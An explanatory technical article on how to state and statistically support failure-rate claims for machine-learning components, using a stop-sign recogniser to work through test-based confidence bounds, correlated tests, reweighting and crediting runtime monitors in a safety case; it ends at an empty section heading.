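# Combining Test Results and Runtime Monitoring in Failure-Rate Claims for Deployed AI Systems

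## What a failure-rate claim says and what evidence can support it

A failure-rate claim is a statement about how often a system will fail in use, such as "at most one failure per 500 uses". Engineers have long made such claims about plant protection systems and other safety equipment. Developers now make them about machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The evidence comes from testing the component before release on cases whose right answers are known, and from monitoring it after release. Monitors record what happens in operation and flag suspected failures or unsuitable conditions.

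Regulators have begun to ask for both test results and runtime monitoring. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, then keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road. The rules don't specify how to combine test results and monitoring records into one number. The first step in this statistical problem is to state the claim properly.

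### The parts of a complete claim

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the simple example of a component that decides whether a camera image shows a stop sign. The vehicle relies on the answer when deciding whether to stop at an intersection.

Suppose the developer announces that this recogniser is "99.8% reliable". We can conclude little from this figure without knowing what "reliable" means. The developer might mean that the recogniser classifies 99.8% of all camera images correctly. But if only one image in 500 shows a stop sign, a component that never reports a stop sign reaches the same figure while missing every one.

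So the developer has to say what counts as a failure. A failure is an output that could lead to harm, in this case missing a stop sign. Reporting a sign where none exists is also a mistake, but Kläs and colleagues leave it out of this target; a developer worried about needless braking would need a second claim. They also leave out misses where the component marks its answer as doubtful, because the vehicle can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. The target therefore covers only undetected failures, which no monitor flags and which trigger no protective response.

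A failure-rate claim also needs a unit, such as failures per demand. A demand is one occasion on which the component has to work, such as an encounter with a stop sign. Kläs and colleagues count images, which is equivalent only if each sign contributes one image. A real car films a sign many times on the approach, and its developer must decide how to combine those frames into one hit or one miss. Rates per hour or per mile are also common, especially for functions that run continuously, but converting between units requires knowing how the system is used. At ten stop signs an hour, 0.002 misses per sign is one miss every 50 hours on average. On a motorway without stop signs, the hourly rate is zero even though the recogniser is no better. The unit also matters for exposure, the amount of monitored operation behind a claim, because a million motorway miles may contain hardly any demands.

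The claim also needs an operating scope, the conditions that the developer designed the system for and that the claim covers. Road-vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain. In the example, it is "public streets in Germany". The operating profile describes how often each kind of condition occurs within that scope.

The target itself is at most 0.002 undetected misses per sign. Developers derive such targets from the top down. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start from the risk that society would accept from the whole system, often by comparison with human performance. They then divide that risk among the components with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into system failures. The stop-sign target is lenient. A car that encounters five stop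 signs a day and just meets the target will have one undetected miss every hundred days on average. Kläs and colleagues accept this because other parts of the vehicle, such as a second source of information about the intersection, should catch some of those misses.

Last, the developer must state how strong the statistical evidence is. Kläs and colleagues ask for a confidence level of 99.99%. With a version number and an expiry date added for illustration, "99.8% reliable" becomes:

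> On public streets in Germany, under the mix of conditions in the fleet's recorded driving, version 1.0 of the recogniser misses, without a warning, at most 0.2% of the stop signs it encounters. This bound has a confidence level of 99.99%. The claim lapses after twelve months, or earlier if the software changes.

Claims about quite different systems can use the same parts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes an example claim for a customer-support chatbot. The claim specifies a population of customers, uses one billing-dispute conversation as the unit, counts only failures above a stated severity, and requires the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below 2.5%. It applies for a stated period and within stated limits on change.

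### Why software that never varies can have a failure rate

A recogniser with fixed software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image in the same state, so if it misses a particular sign in a particular light, it will miss it on every exact repeat. Kläs and colleagues report that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software because such systematic failures make a probability seem out of place.

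The *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a handbook on software reliability, locate the uncertainty in the inputs. The response to each input is fixed, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. In the notation of probability:

failure rate per demand = Σₓ P(x) · F(x)

Here x runs over all possible demands, P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the software fails on x and 0 otherwise. F is a property of the software, and P, the operating profile, is a property of the environment in which it is used. A recogniser that misses every snow-covered sign and reads all the others would have a failure rate of 0.001, half the target, in a city where snow covers one in a thousand of the signs encountered. In a mountain district where snow covers one in a hundred, its failure rate would be 0.01, five times the target.

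Some software can produce different outputs from the same input, including language models, which usually generate text partly at random. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) treats the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, as one more input. The failure rate still depends on the profile. Zhao cites scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for the older model GPT-4o on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. A plain weighted average gives 87% if nine tasks in ten resemble the first set, and 59% if nine in ten resemble the second.

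Counting bugs is a poor way to estimate a failure rate because some bugs cause failures far more often than others. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults were each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

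Some safety engineers dispute this use of probability. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) answers two critics who called it "flawed" to model software runs as a Bernoulli process, that is, as independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin replies that their examples violate the model's conditions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the developer still has to show that the conditions hold. Zhao lists them for the simple case: demands drawn independently from one profile, a fixed configuration that resets between demands, and an accurate judgement of each outcome. Ten signs passed on one foggy morning are hardly independent trials, because the same fog affects them all. When outcomes are correlated like this, Zhao warns, 2,000 observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

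### Confidence level and Bayesian probability

Suppose a test on 1,500 stop signs produces no misses. If the true failure rate were above 0.002, a result with no misses would occur less than 5% of the time. The developer may therefore state 0.002 as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, bounds computed in this way would hold at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the recogniser meets its target, because this particular bound either holds or does not. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misinterpretation widespread even among people with long experience. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% figure itself depends on all the assumptions behind the calculation being correct.

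Calculating the probability that the claim is true requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate before the new data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution afterwards. In an artificially simple example, recognisers come in two kinds, good ones that miss 0.001 of signs and bad ones that miss 0.003. If nine in ten recognisers from this developer are good, the clean run on 1,500 signs raises the probability that this one is good to more than 99%. If only one in ten is good, the same run raises it to 69%, although the confidence level is 95% in both cases.

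Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, write that the two notions have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either. The Bayesian number is the answer to the question a regulator or passenger would naturally ask. But when tests show few or no failures, as they usually do for a safe system, that number depends heavily on the prior, which is what the assessor assumed before testing. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience can introduce unjustified optimism.

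### What tests and operation can each provide

The main advantage of a test is that people have established the right answers beforehand. They have recorded whether each image shows a stop sign, so every miss can be counted. They sometimes make mistakes, so Kläs and colleagues estimate how many labels are wrong and include that estimate in the bound.

A test measures a failure rate only if its cases resemble those in use. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which mostly uses hard or suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already deployed. A collection of half-hidden, graffiti-covered signs is excellent for finding the recogniser's weaknesses, but the share it misses is not an estimate of its failure rate on an ordinary street unless the developer corrects for how rare such signs are. The *Guidelines for statistical testing* recommend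 drawing test cases with the same probabilities as in real operation, and warn that the accuracy of the result depends crucially on how well the developer does this. This is difficult for open roads, because the test images come from the past and from places where somebody chose to take pictures.

Data from operation reflect the real conditions of use, but they usually don't include the correct answers needed to identify failures. If a car fails to detect a stop sign, drives past it and meets no cross traffic, the data may contain no trace of the mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can sometimes work out the correct answer from what happened next. In one large American field trial of vehicle warning systems, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside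 synchronised video, which let them identify valid, false and missed alerts. For stop signs, an accurate map or a later pass by another car might show that the first car missed one.

Collecting evidence from real use exposes people to a test they did not volunteer for. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, examines how European rules handle driving systems whose behaviour no laboratory can fully verify. The rules limit the systems' operating scope and rely on surveillance after sale, which in Eriksson's view enrols the public in a continuously extended experiment. Shadow mode partly addresses this problem by having a component process real inputs while something else controls the vehicle. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe outputs gathered this way as "safe probes". This makes the data safe to collect, but someone still has to determine which outputs were wrong.

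### The two jobs of a monitor

A monitor can prevent harm by flagging a doubtful image so that the car slows down, and it can produce evidence by storing the event for later analysis. A device that brakes at every doubt but saves nothing protects passengers while giving the developer little evidence. A recorder that uploads its video overnight may be a better source of data, even though it prevents no accident that day.

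A monitor's intervention can also make it harder to tell whether the system would have failed. Salako and Muhammad point out that if the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, typically by simulation, and their answer then depends on the simulation. An anomaly, meaning any event that the monitor flags, should therefore not be counted as a failure until analysts have checked it, because it may be a false alarm.

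A log with no flagged failures is even harder to interpret, because it could come from a recogniser that misses nothing or from a bad recogniser paired with a monitor that never fires. The detection rate, which is the share of failures that the monitor flags, distinguishes the two cases. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two needless interventions, two missed interventions and 49,996 correct decisions. Compiling such a tally requires someone to determine the right answer for the decisions where the monitor raised no alarm as well as for those where it did.

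### The premises of a combined claim

Developers of safety-critical systems set out their reasoning in a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe") into narrower ones until each rests on something that people can check. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles follow this approach, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A failure-rate claim is one of the narrower claims, and when it draws on both tests and monitoring it needs five premises of its own:

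1. Within the operating scope, the recogniser misses at most a stated share of stop signs, whether or not a warning follows. Tests supply this bound and its confidence level.
2. At most a stated share of demands falls outside the scope.
3. The monitor flags at least a stated share of the misses.
4. The exposure record is complete: it contains every stop sign encountered in monitored operation and every miss that the monitor flagged.
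5. The software, the monitor and the operating conditions stay as they were when the developer gathered the evidence, or the developer tracks the changes and corrects the claim for them.

Most of this list comes from Kläs and colleagues, who combine the test bound, the share of uses outside the scope and the detection rate in one formula. They assume the worst case, that every use outside the scope is a failure, because nobody can test the recogniser representatively on everything it was not designed for. In their example, 0.0005 of uses fall outside the scope, say because the car has crossed into France, and these alone use up a quarter of the 0.002 target.

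The calculation needs no exposure record. The detection rate also comes from labelled images, so a developer could finish the argument before selling the first car. Operating experience adds a check that does not depend on the test images. If the monitor flags many more misses per thousand signs than the test bound allows, something in the argument is wrong. Developers can build such checks into the safety case as safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds that count against a claim when crossed.

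The requirement that conditions stay the same or are tracked is hard to meet. Germany may redesign its stop signs, and the developer will almost certainly update the software. The miles driven by version 1.0 support a claim about version 1.1 only if the developer can argue that the update did not make the recogniser worse.

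## What tests before release can establish on their own

Before release, a developer has no operating record, so the failure-rate claim rests on labelled test cases alone. For the stop-sign recogniser, these cases can put an upper bound on p, the probability that it misses the next sign it encounters. The bound covers every miss, including those a monitor would flag.

### A test without failures

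Suppose the developer picks n signs independently, in the proportions in which cars encounter them, and the recogniser misses none. It reads each sign correctly with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at confidence level C is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives −n ln(1 − p) = −ln(1 − C). Since −ln(1 − p) is never smaller than p, it follows that

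p ≤ −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Meeting the target of 0.002 takes 1,497 signs without a miss, or 4,601 at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues ask for. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore about triples the number of signs needed, while dividing the target by ten multiplies it by ten.

A recogniser can meet the target and still be unlikely to pass the test. One that misses one sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,497 signs without a miss. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one sign in 14,000.

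### When the test finds failures

A miss doesn't sink the claim, but it raises the bound. With k misses among n signs, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have probability 1 − C:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C

If the recogniser misses one of 1,500 test signs, the sum has two terms, (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ for no misses and 1,500 · p · (1 − p)¹⁴⁹⁹ for exactly one. At p = 0.00316 they are about 0.009 and 0.041, which add up to 0.05, so 0.00316 is the upper bound at 95% confidence. This is well above the target of 0.002, even though the recogniser missed only 0.0007 of the test signs. To meet the target, the developer needs 2,371 signs with one miss, or about 3,150 with two.

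The developer should choose the size of the test beforehand. A developer who plans for 1,497 signs, sees one miss and then extends the test to 2,371 has given the recogniser two chances to pass. If its true miss rate is just above the limit, the probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Once developers retrain the recogniser after a miss, the earlier test results describe only the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Even when repairs work, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first and the remaining ones take longer to show up. In the paper's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean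 time to failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

### Very rare harms

The 3/n rule requires very large amounts of testing when the harm is rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock applied it to deaths on American roads, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

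This is the best case. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more frequent harms takes fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

Aviation sets an even stricter target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, but they argue that nobody can confirm by testing that software meets it. In their Bayesian analysis, if software has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer has no prior knowledge about it, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is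 t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A 50% chance of running another billion hours without failing therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini show that those beliefs would have to be almost as strong as the conclusion.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year, using classical statistics, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them fast. If a system gets one input a month in use and a test takes a tenth of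 a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. For road images, this means collecting and labelling new scenes, so an image classifier does not qualify for the exception just because a computer can run it on many images a second.

Tests before release can establish moderate failure rates on their own. British nuclear guidelines of the time, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Showing that rate at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If the plant needs more safety, its designers have to add separate protection, much as meeting the stop-sign target depends on a second source of information about the intersection.

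### Planning a test with Hoeffding's inequality

Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that a certificate covers. The developer would then show statistically that the network meets the limit. They write that a developer who needs to show the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they don't give the formula or the number.

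In its standard form, the inequality concerns n independent results that each lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / (2t²)

Certifying a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ requires the observed rate plus the tolerance t to be no more than 10⁻⁹. So t can be at most 10⁻⁹, and it can be that large only if the test finds no failures. The table compares the resulting sample sizes with those from the failure-free binomial bound.

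| Target rate | Confidence level | Failure-free binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 95% | 1,497 | 374,000 |
| 0.002 | 99.99% | 4,601 | 1.15 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many samples as the binomial calculation. The inequality uses only the range of the results, so it has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, whose results vary the most. The binomial calculation also uses the fact that results vary very little when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could keep safe systems from being certified. No system could be shown to meet the aviation target with Hoeffding's inequality, since nobody can collect 10¹⁸ independent samples. Collecting the 4.6 billion labelled images that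 the binomial calculation requires is also unrealistic.

The tool they rely on, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), has so far been used with an error tolerance of 5%, which is 50 million times 10⁻⁹. Levy and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each of 100 images per category, the tool generated slightly disturbed copies and estimated how often the disturbance would change the network's answer. It then averaged these estimates. With only 100 images, Hoeffding's inequality in its standard form allows up to a 61% chance that the average is too favourable by more than the tolerance. Levy and colleagues report chances below 0.16% because they assume that the estimates stay within five standard deviations. A rare image on which the network does very badly would break that assumption, and such images matter most for safety.

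The tool measures only images that the network already classifies correctly, so the resulting score is not a failure rate either. A recogniser could miss every snow-covered stop sign without lowering its score. The CIFAR10 network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet every category scored above 99.5%.

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system, but leave certifying a real one to future work. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, whereas the tests yield a probability of error per image. If the camera takes ten images a second and any error counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even the binomial bound would then require more than 10¹⁴ tests without an error.

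### What the test cases have to be like

All these sample sizes assume that the developer draws test cases from the same distribution as the demands the system will face in operation. Otherwise, two careful testers can measure different accuracies for the same classifier. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an example in which one tester measures 94% with mostly cat pictures and the other measures 86% with mostly dog pictures.

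The recogniser must not have seen the test images during training. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, a network misclassified 1.9% of its training images but 8.5% of unseen ones. A test set also loses its value when the developer uses it to choose between versions. If twenty versions all have failure rates just above the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer therefore needs fresh images for the final test. The labels must also be correct, or the bound must allow for labelling errors.

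Finally, the results must be independent, which thirty frames of one sign are not.

### Correlated results

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model in which each result can depend on the one before. The overall failure rate is still p, but a second number, λ, gives the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without a failure becomes

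(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ) · p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, a failure doesn't make another failure more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is larger than p, failures cluster, with long failure-free stretches between them, and a test can easily fall within one of those stretches. The next table applies the formula to a recogniser that misses 0.2% of signs.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss (λ) | Average length of a run of misses | Chance of no miss in 1,500 signs | Clean signs needed for 95% confidence |
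|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 1,497 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | about 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | about 15,000 |
| 1 | endless | 99.8% | no number is enough |

If misses come in runs of ten, for example because fog lasts for ten signs, the developer needs to test ten times as many signs as it would if misses were independent. If the results are completely correlated, the first determines all the others, so further tests add no information.

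In practice the developer doesn't know λ, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a probability to correlation. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the target consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In one example, the target is 10⁻⁴ and the assessor gives a 5% probability to failures coming in clusters. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the target rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean run is improbable for any system that fails occasionally and independently, but quite probable if all the tests were too easy or the procedure for judging the answers overlooks failures.

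The fall towards zero depends on a deliberately pessimistic calculation, which assigns the assessor's doubt to the most damaging case, where the tests are completely correlated and the failure rate is above the target. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the fall also disappears if the assessor sees a real chance that the software has no faults. Fault-free software may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but they do not expect it of the machine-learning software in driverless cars. For such cars, a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than no failures would, because they are evidence against complete correlation.

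More tests of the same kind cannot resolve this doubt. The developer has to show that the tests are varied, for example by using one image per sign and signs from many drives, and that the checking procedure catches misses planted on purpose.

### Reweighting tests to match expected use

A developer whose test set contains too many difficult cases can correct for this by weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in use. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 clear signs and 500 partly covered by snow, while only 2% of signs in use are snowy. The recogniser reads all the clear signs and misses five of the snowy ones. Its failure rate on the test set is 0.0033, but the weighted estimate for operation is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, a tenth of the target.

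The upper bound on the overall failure rate, however, is twice the target. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error in each group, the bounds are 0.0037 for clear signs and 0.023 for snowy ones, and their weighted sum is 0.0041. Most of that comes from the clear signs, because 1,000 of them are too few to give a tight bound for a condition that makes up 98% of use.

In general, the right weight for a test case is its probability in operation divided by its probability of entering the test set. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) notes that both are usually unknown, so developers must estimate the weights from unlabelled data. Estimating the weights is easier if the developer picks the tests at random from recorded operation, favouring suspicious cases by a known amount. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares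 several such methods, which are designed to find failures while still estimating the operational failure rate by correcting for each case's chance of selection.

Dong and colleagues take reweighting further. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that the right answer should not change within a cell. They estimate from recorded data how much of the expected use falls into each cell, and measure the failure rate within it by trying random inputs. The overall rate is the weighted sum

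p = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

where wᵢ is the cell's share of use and pᵢ its failure rate. In a demonstration with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cell failure rates was 0.0030 and the weighted sum 0.0049. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, which was also where most of the use occurred.

The uncertainty of this estimate is less clear. Dong and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

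For images, there are far too many possible cells to examine them all, so the method compresses the images to a few features and samples a limited number of small regions. Dong and colleagues tried it on a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The method still assumes that the recorded data represent future use, which they concede is often untrue of training data because developers tend to balance the categories. Many cells in the demonstration also contained no labelled data. In those cells, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a classifier that is consistently wrong there appears to make no errors.

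## Crediting a monitor in the failure-rate bound

The stop-sign target covers only misses without a warning, but the test counts every miss, so a developer who relies on the test alone has to meet a stricter standard than the target sets. The test also leaves out signs beyond the operating scope, which the car will sometimes encounter. The formula that Kläs and colleagues propose corrects for both problems. In the earlier safety arguments they reviewed, runtime monitors counted only qualitatively, if at all. According to Herd and colleagues, industrial safety cases still combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

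### The formula step by step

The calculation uses four quantities:

- p is the share of signs within the scope that the recogniser misses.
- q is the share of signs that lie outside the scope.
- d is the detection rate, the share of misses within the scope that the monitor flags.
- e is the share of signs outside the scope that some check flags.

A sign lies within the scope with probability 1 − q. It then leads to an undetected failure if the recogniser misses it and the monitor stays silent, which has probability p(1 − d). Outside the scope, where every use counts as a failure, only the checks that recognise such situations can help. Adding the two cases gives

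undetected failures per sign ≤ p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − e)

Kläs and colleagues assume a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, and the target is still 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. If the car never leaves the scope and has no monitor, the formula reduces to p. The developer then needs a test bound of 0.002, and Kläs and colleagues allow fewer than 149 misses. (By the exact binomial bound, 149 would still pass.)

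The next step allows for the 0.0005 of uses outside the scope. A developer would estimate this share from fleet data on where the cars have been, from recorded images and from how often the authorities have changed traffic signs. The estimate grows over time, because signs and streets change. The test now has to show that

p ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

The monitor offsets some of this. Suppose the recogniser misses about 200 of the test signs and the monitor flags 85 of those misses, or 42.5%. Because there are so few misses, the lower bound on the detection rate at 99.99% confidence is only about 0.30. The developer can therefore count on the monitor to remove 30% of the misses, and the limit on p rises to 0.0015 / (0.9995 × 0.70), or 0.0021.

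Finally, the car can use its satellite position to check whether it is in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the uses outside the scope occur abroad and that the check catches 99% of those. So e is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the share of uses that are outside the scope and undetected falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. The limit on p rises to 0.0025.

| Evidence included | Test bound needed | Misses allowed in 100,000 signs |
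|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 | 149 |
| Uses outside the scope | 0.0015 | about 106 |
| Monitor with a detection rate of 0.30 | 0.0021 | about 161 |
| Position check | 0.0025 | about 192 |

In a million encounters, a recogniser at this last limit would miss about 2,500 signs within the scope, and the monitor would flag 750 of them. Of the 500 signs outside the scope, the position check would flag about 250. That leaves roughly 2,000 undetected failures, which is the target.

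### An approximation that can go wrong

The formula above differs slightly from the one that Kläs and colleagues use. They subtract p · d for the misses that the monitor flags, although d applies only within the scope and the correct amount is p(1 − q)d. Their version is

p(1 − q − d) + q(1 − e)

It understates the rate of undetected failures by p · q · d. In the example, the difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, far too small to matter.

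The error matters when both q and d are large. Suppose a car spends a tenth of its time abroad (q = 0.1) and has an excellent monitor (d = 0.9). These values satisfy Kläs and colleagues' condition that d must not exceed 1 − q. But 1 − q − d is then zero, so the recogniser's miss rate drops out of their formula. If the position check catches 99% of the uses abroad, their formula gives 0.001 for any recogniser, even one that misses every stop sign. The exact formula gives 0.09p + 0.001, which is 0.0055 for a recogniser that misses one sign in twenty. The exact formula is no harder to use, so there is no reason to prefer the approximation.

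In either version, the developer has to use an upper bound for p and lower bounds for d and e. An upper bound for q is the cautious choice as long as an undetected failure is more likely outside the scope than within it.

### Measuring the detection rate

The 200 misses in the example are the number expected from a recogniser that misses a fraction 0.002 of 100,000 signs. A recogniser that actually missed 200 signs in the test would fail, even with full credit for the monitor and the position check, because its upper bound would be about 0.0026 and the highest limit in the table is 0.0025.

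A recogniser with 150 misses is a better example of the method, because its test results alone narrowly fail to support the claim. If the monitor flags 64 of the misses, about the same share as before, the lower bound on d is 0.28. The upper bound on p is 0.0020, and the formula gives 0.0017 undetected failures per sign, so the claim holds once the monitor is credited.

If the monitor ran on the same test images, the developer can also skip the detection rate and count the misses that the monitor didn't flag. In the original example there are 115 of them, and the upper bound on their rate is 0.0016. Adding 0.00025 for uses outside the scope gives 0.0019, which meets the target. With separate bounds for p and d, the same data give 0.0021, which exceeds the target. The separate bounds are more pessimistic because they assume that the recogniser and the monitor are both as poor as the data allow.

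A developer needs the separate detection rate if the monitor is measured on another collection of images, for instance because the main test produced too few misses. This problem is common because a better recogniser produces fewer misses on which to measure the monitor. With 50 misses, of which the monitor flags 21, the lower bound on d falls to about 0.18. Difficult images would supply more misses, but the monitor might catch those more or less often than the misses that occur in ordinary driving.

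The formula also has no term for false alarms. A monitor that flags every image has a detection rate of 1 and would eliminate undetected failures, but the car would brake constantly. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this extreme case as safe but useless. A developer who claims credit for a monitor should therefore report its false-alarm rate at the same setting.

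A flag also does not prevent harm by itself. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) treats detection and prevention as different obligations, and calls for evidence on how quickly the monitor reacts and whether the fallback response works. In the stop sign example, the warning has to come while the car can still slow down. If the response succeeds for only 90% of the flagged misses, the usable detection rate falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and the limit on p falls from 0.0025 to 0.0024.

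### Wrong labels

All these figures depend on the labels in the test set being correct. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images, or the same people label them twice. They then assume that every wrong label hides a miss. This is pessimistic but not absurd, because images that confuse people often confuse the recogniser too.

With 0.001 of the labels wrong, the true miss rate may be 0.001 higher than the rate measured in the test. When the claim rests on tests alone, the test must therefore bound the miss rate at 0.001 instead of 0.002, so Kläs and colleagues allow fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The limits in the other three steps fall from 0.0015 to 0.0005, 0.0021 to 0.0011, and 0.0025 to 0.0015. If some uses are outside the scope and there is no monitor, only about 25 misses would be acceptable.

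The last two of these figures give the monitor more credit than the evidence supports. Subtracting 0.001 from the limit of 0.0021 implies that the monitor also catches 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels. But the developer measured the detection rate on visible misses, and the monitor may fail on the same images that the labeller got wrong. Without that credit, the limits fall from 0.0011 to about 0.0007 and from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

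The labelling errors that matter are also hard to find. A test set of images labelled "stop sign" leaves out any sign the labeller overlooked, so the developer has to look for those signs among the images labelled as having none. If one image in 500 shows a stop sign, a test set of 100,000 signs comes from about 50 million images. At an error rate of 0.001, about 100 overlooked signs are scattered among those images.

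Kläs and colleagues planned to try their framework on several real applications. A follow-up paper, *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), presents software that helps developers assemble such arguments and demonstrates it on wrong labels in traffic-sign images. In the demonstration, a statistical method picks out labels that are probably wrong, and people check and correct them. However, this evidence belongs to a separate part of the safety case, which argues that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The demonstration doesn't estimate how many wrong labels remain, which the formula requires.

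### Confidence in several bounds at once

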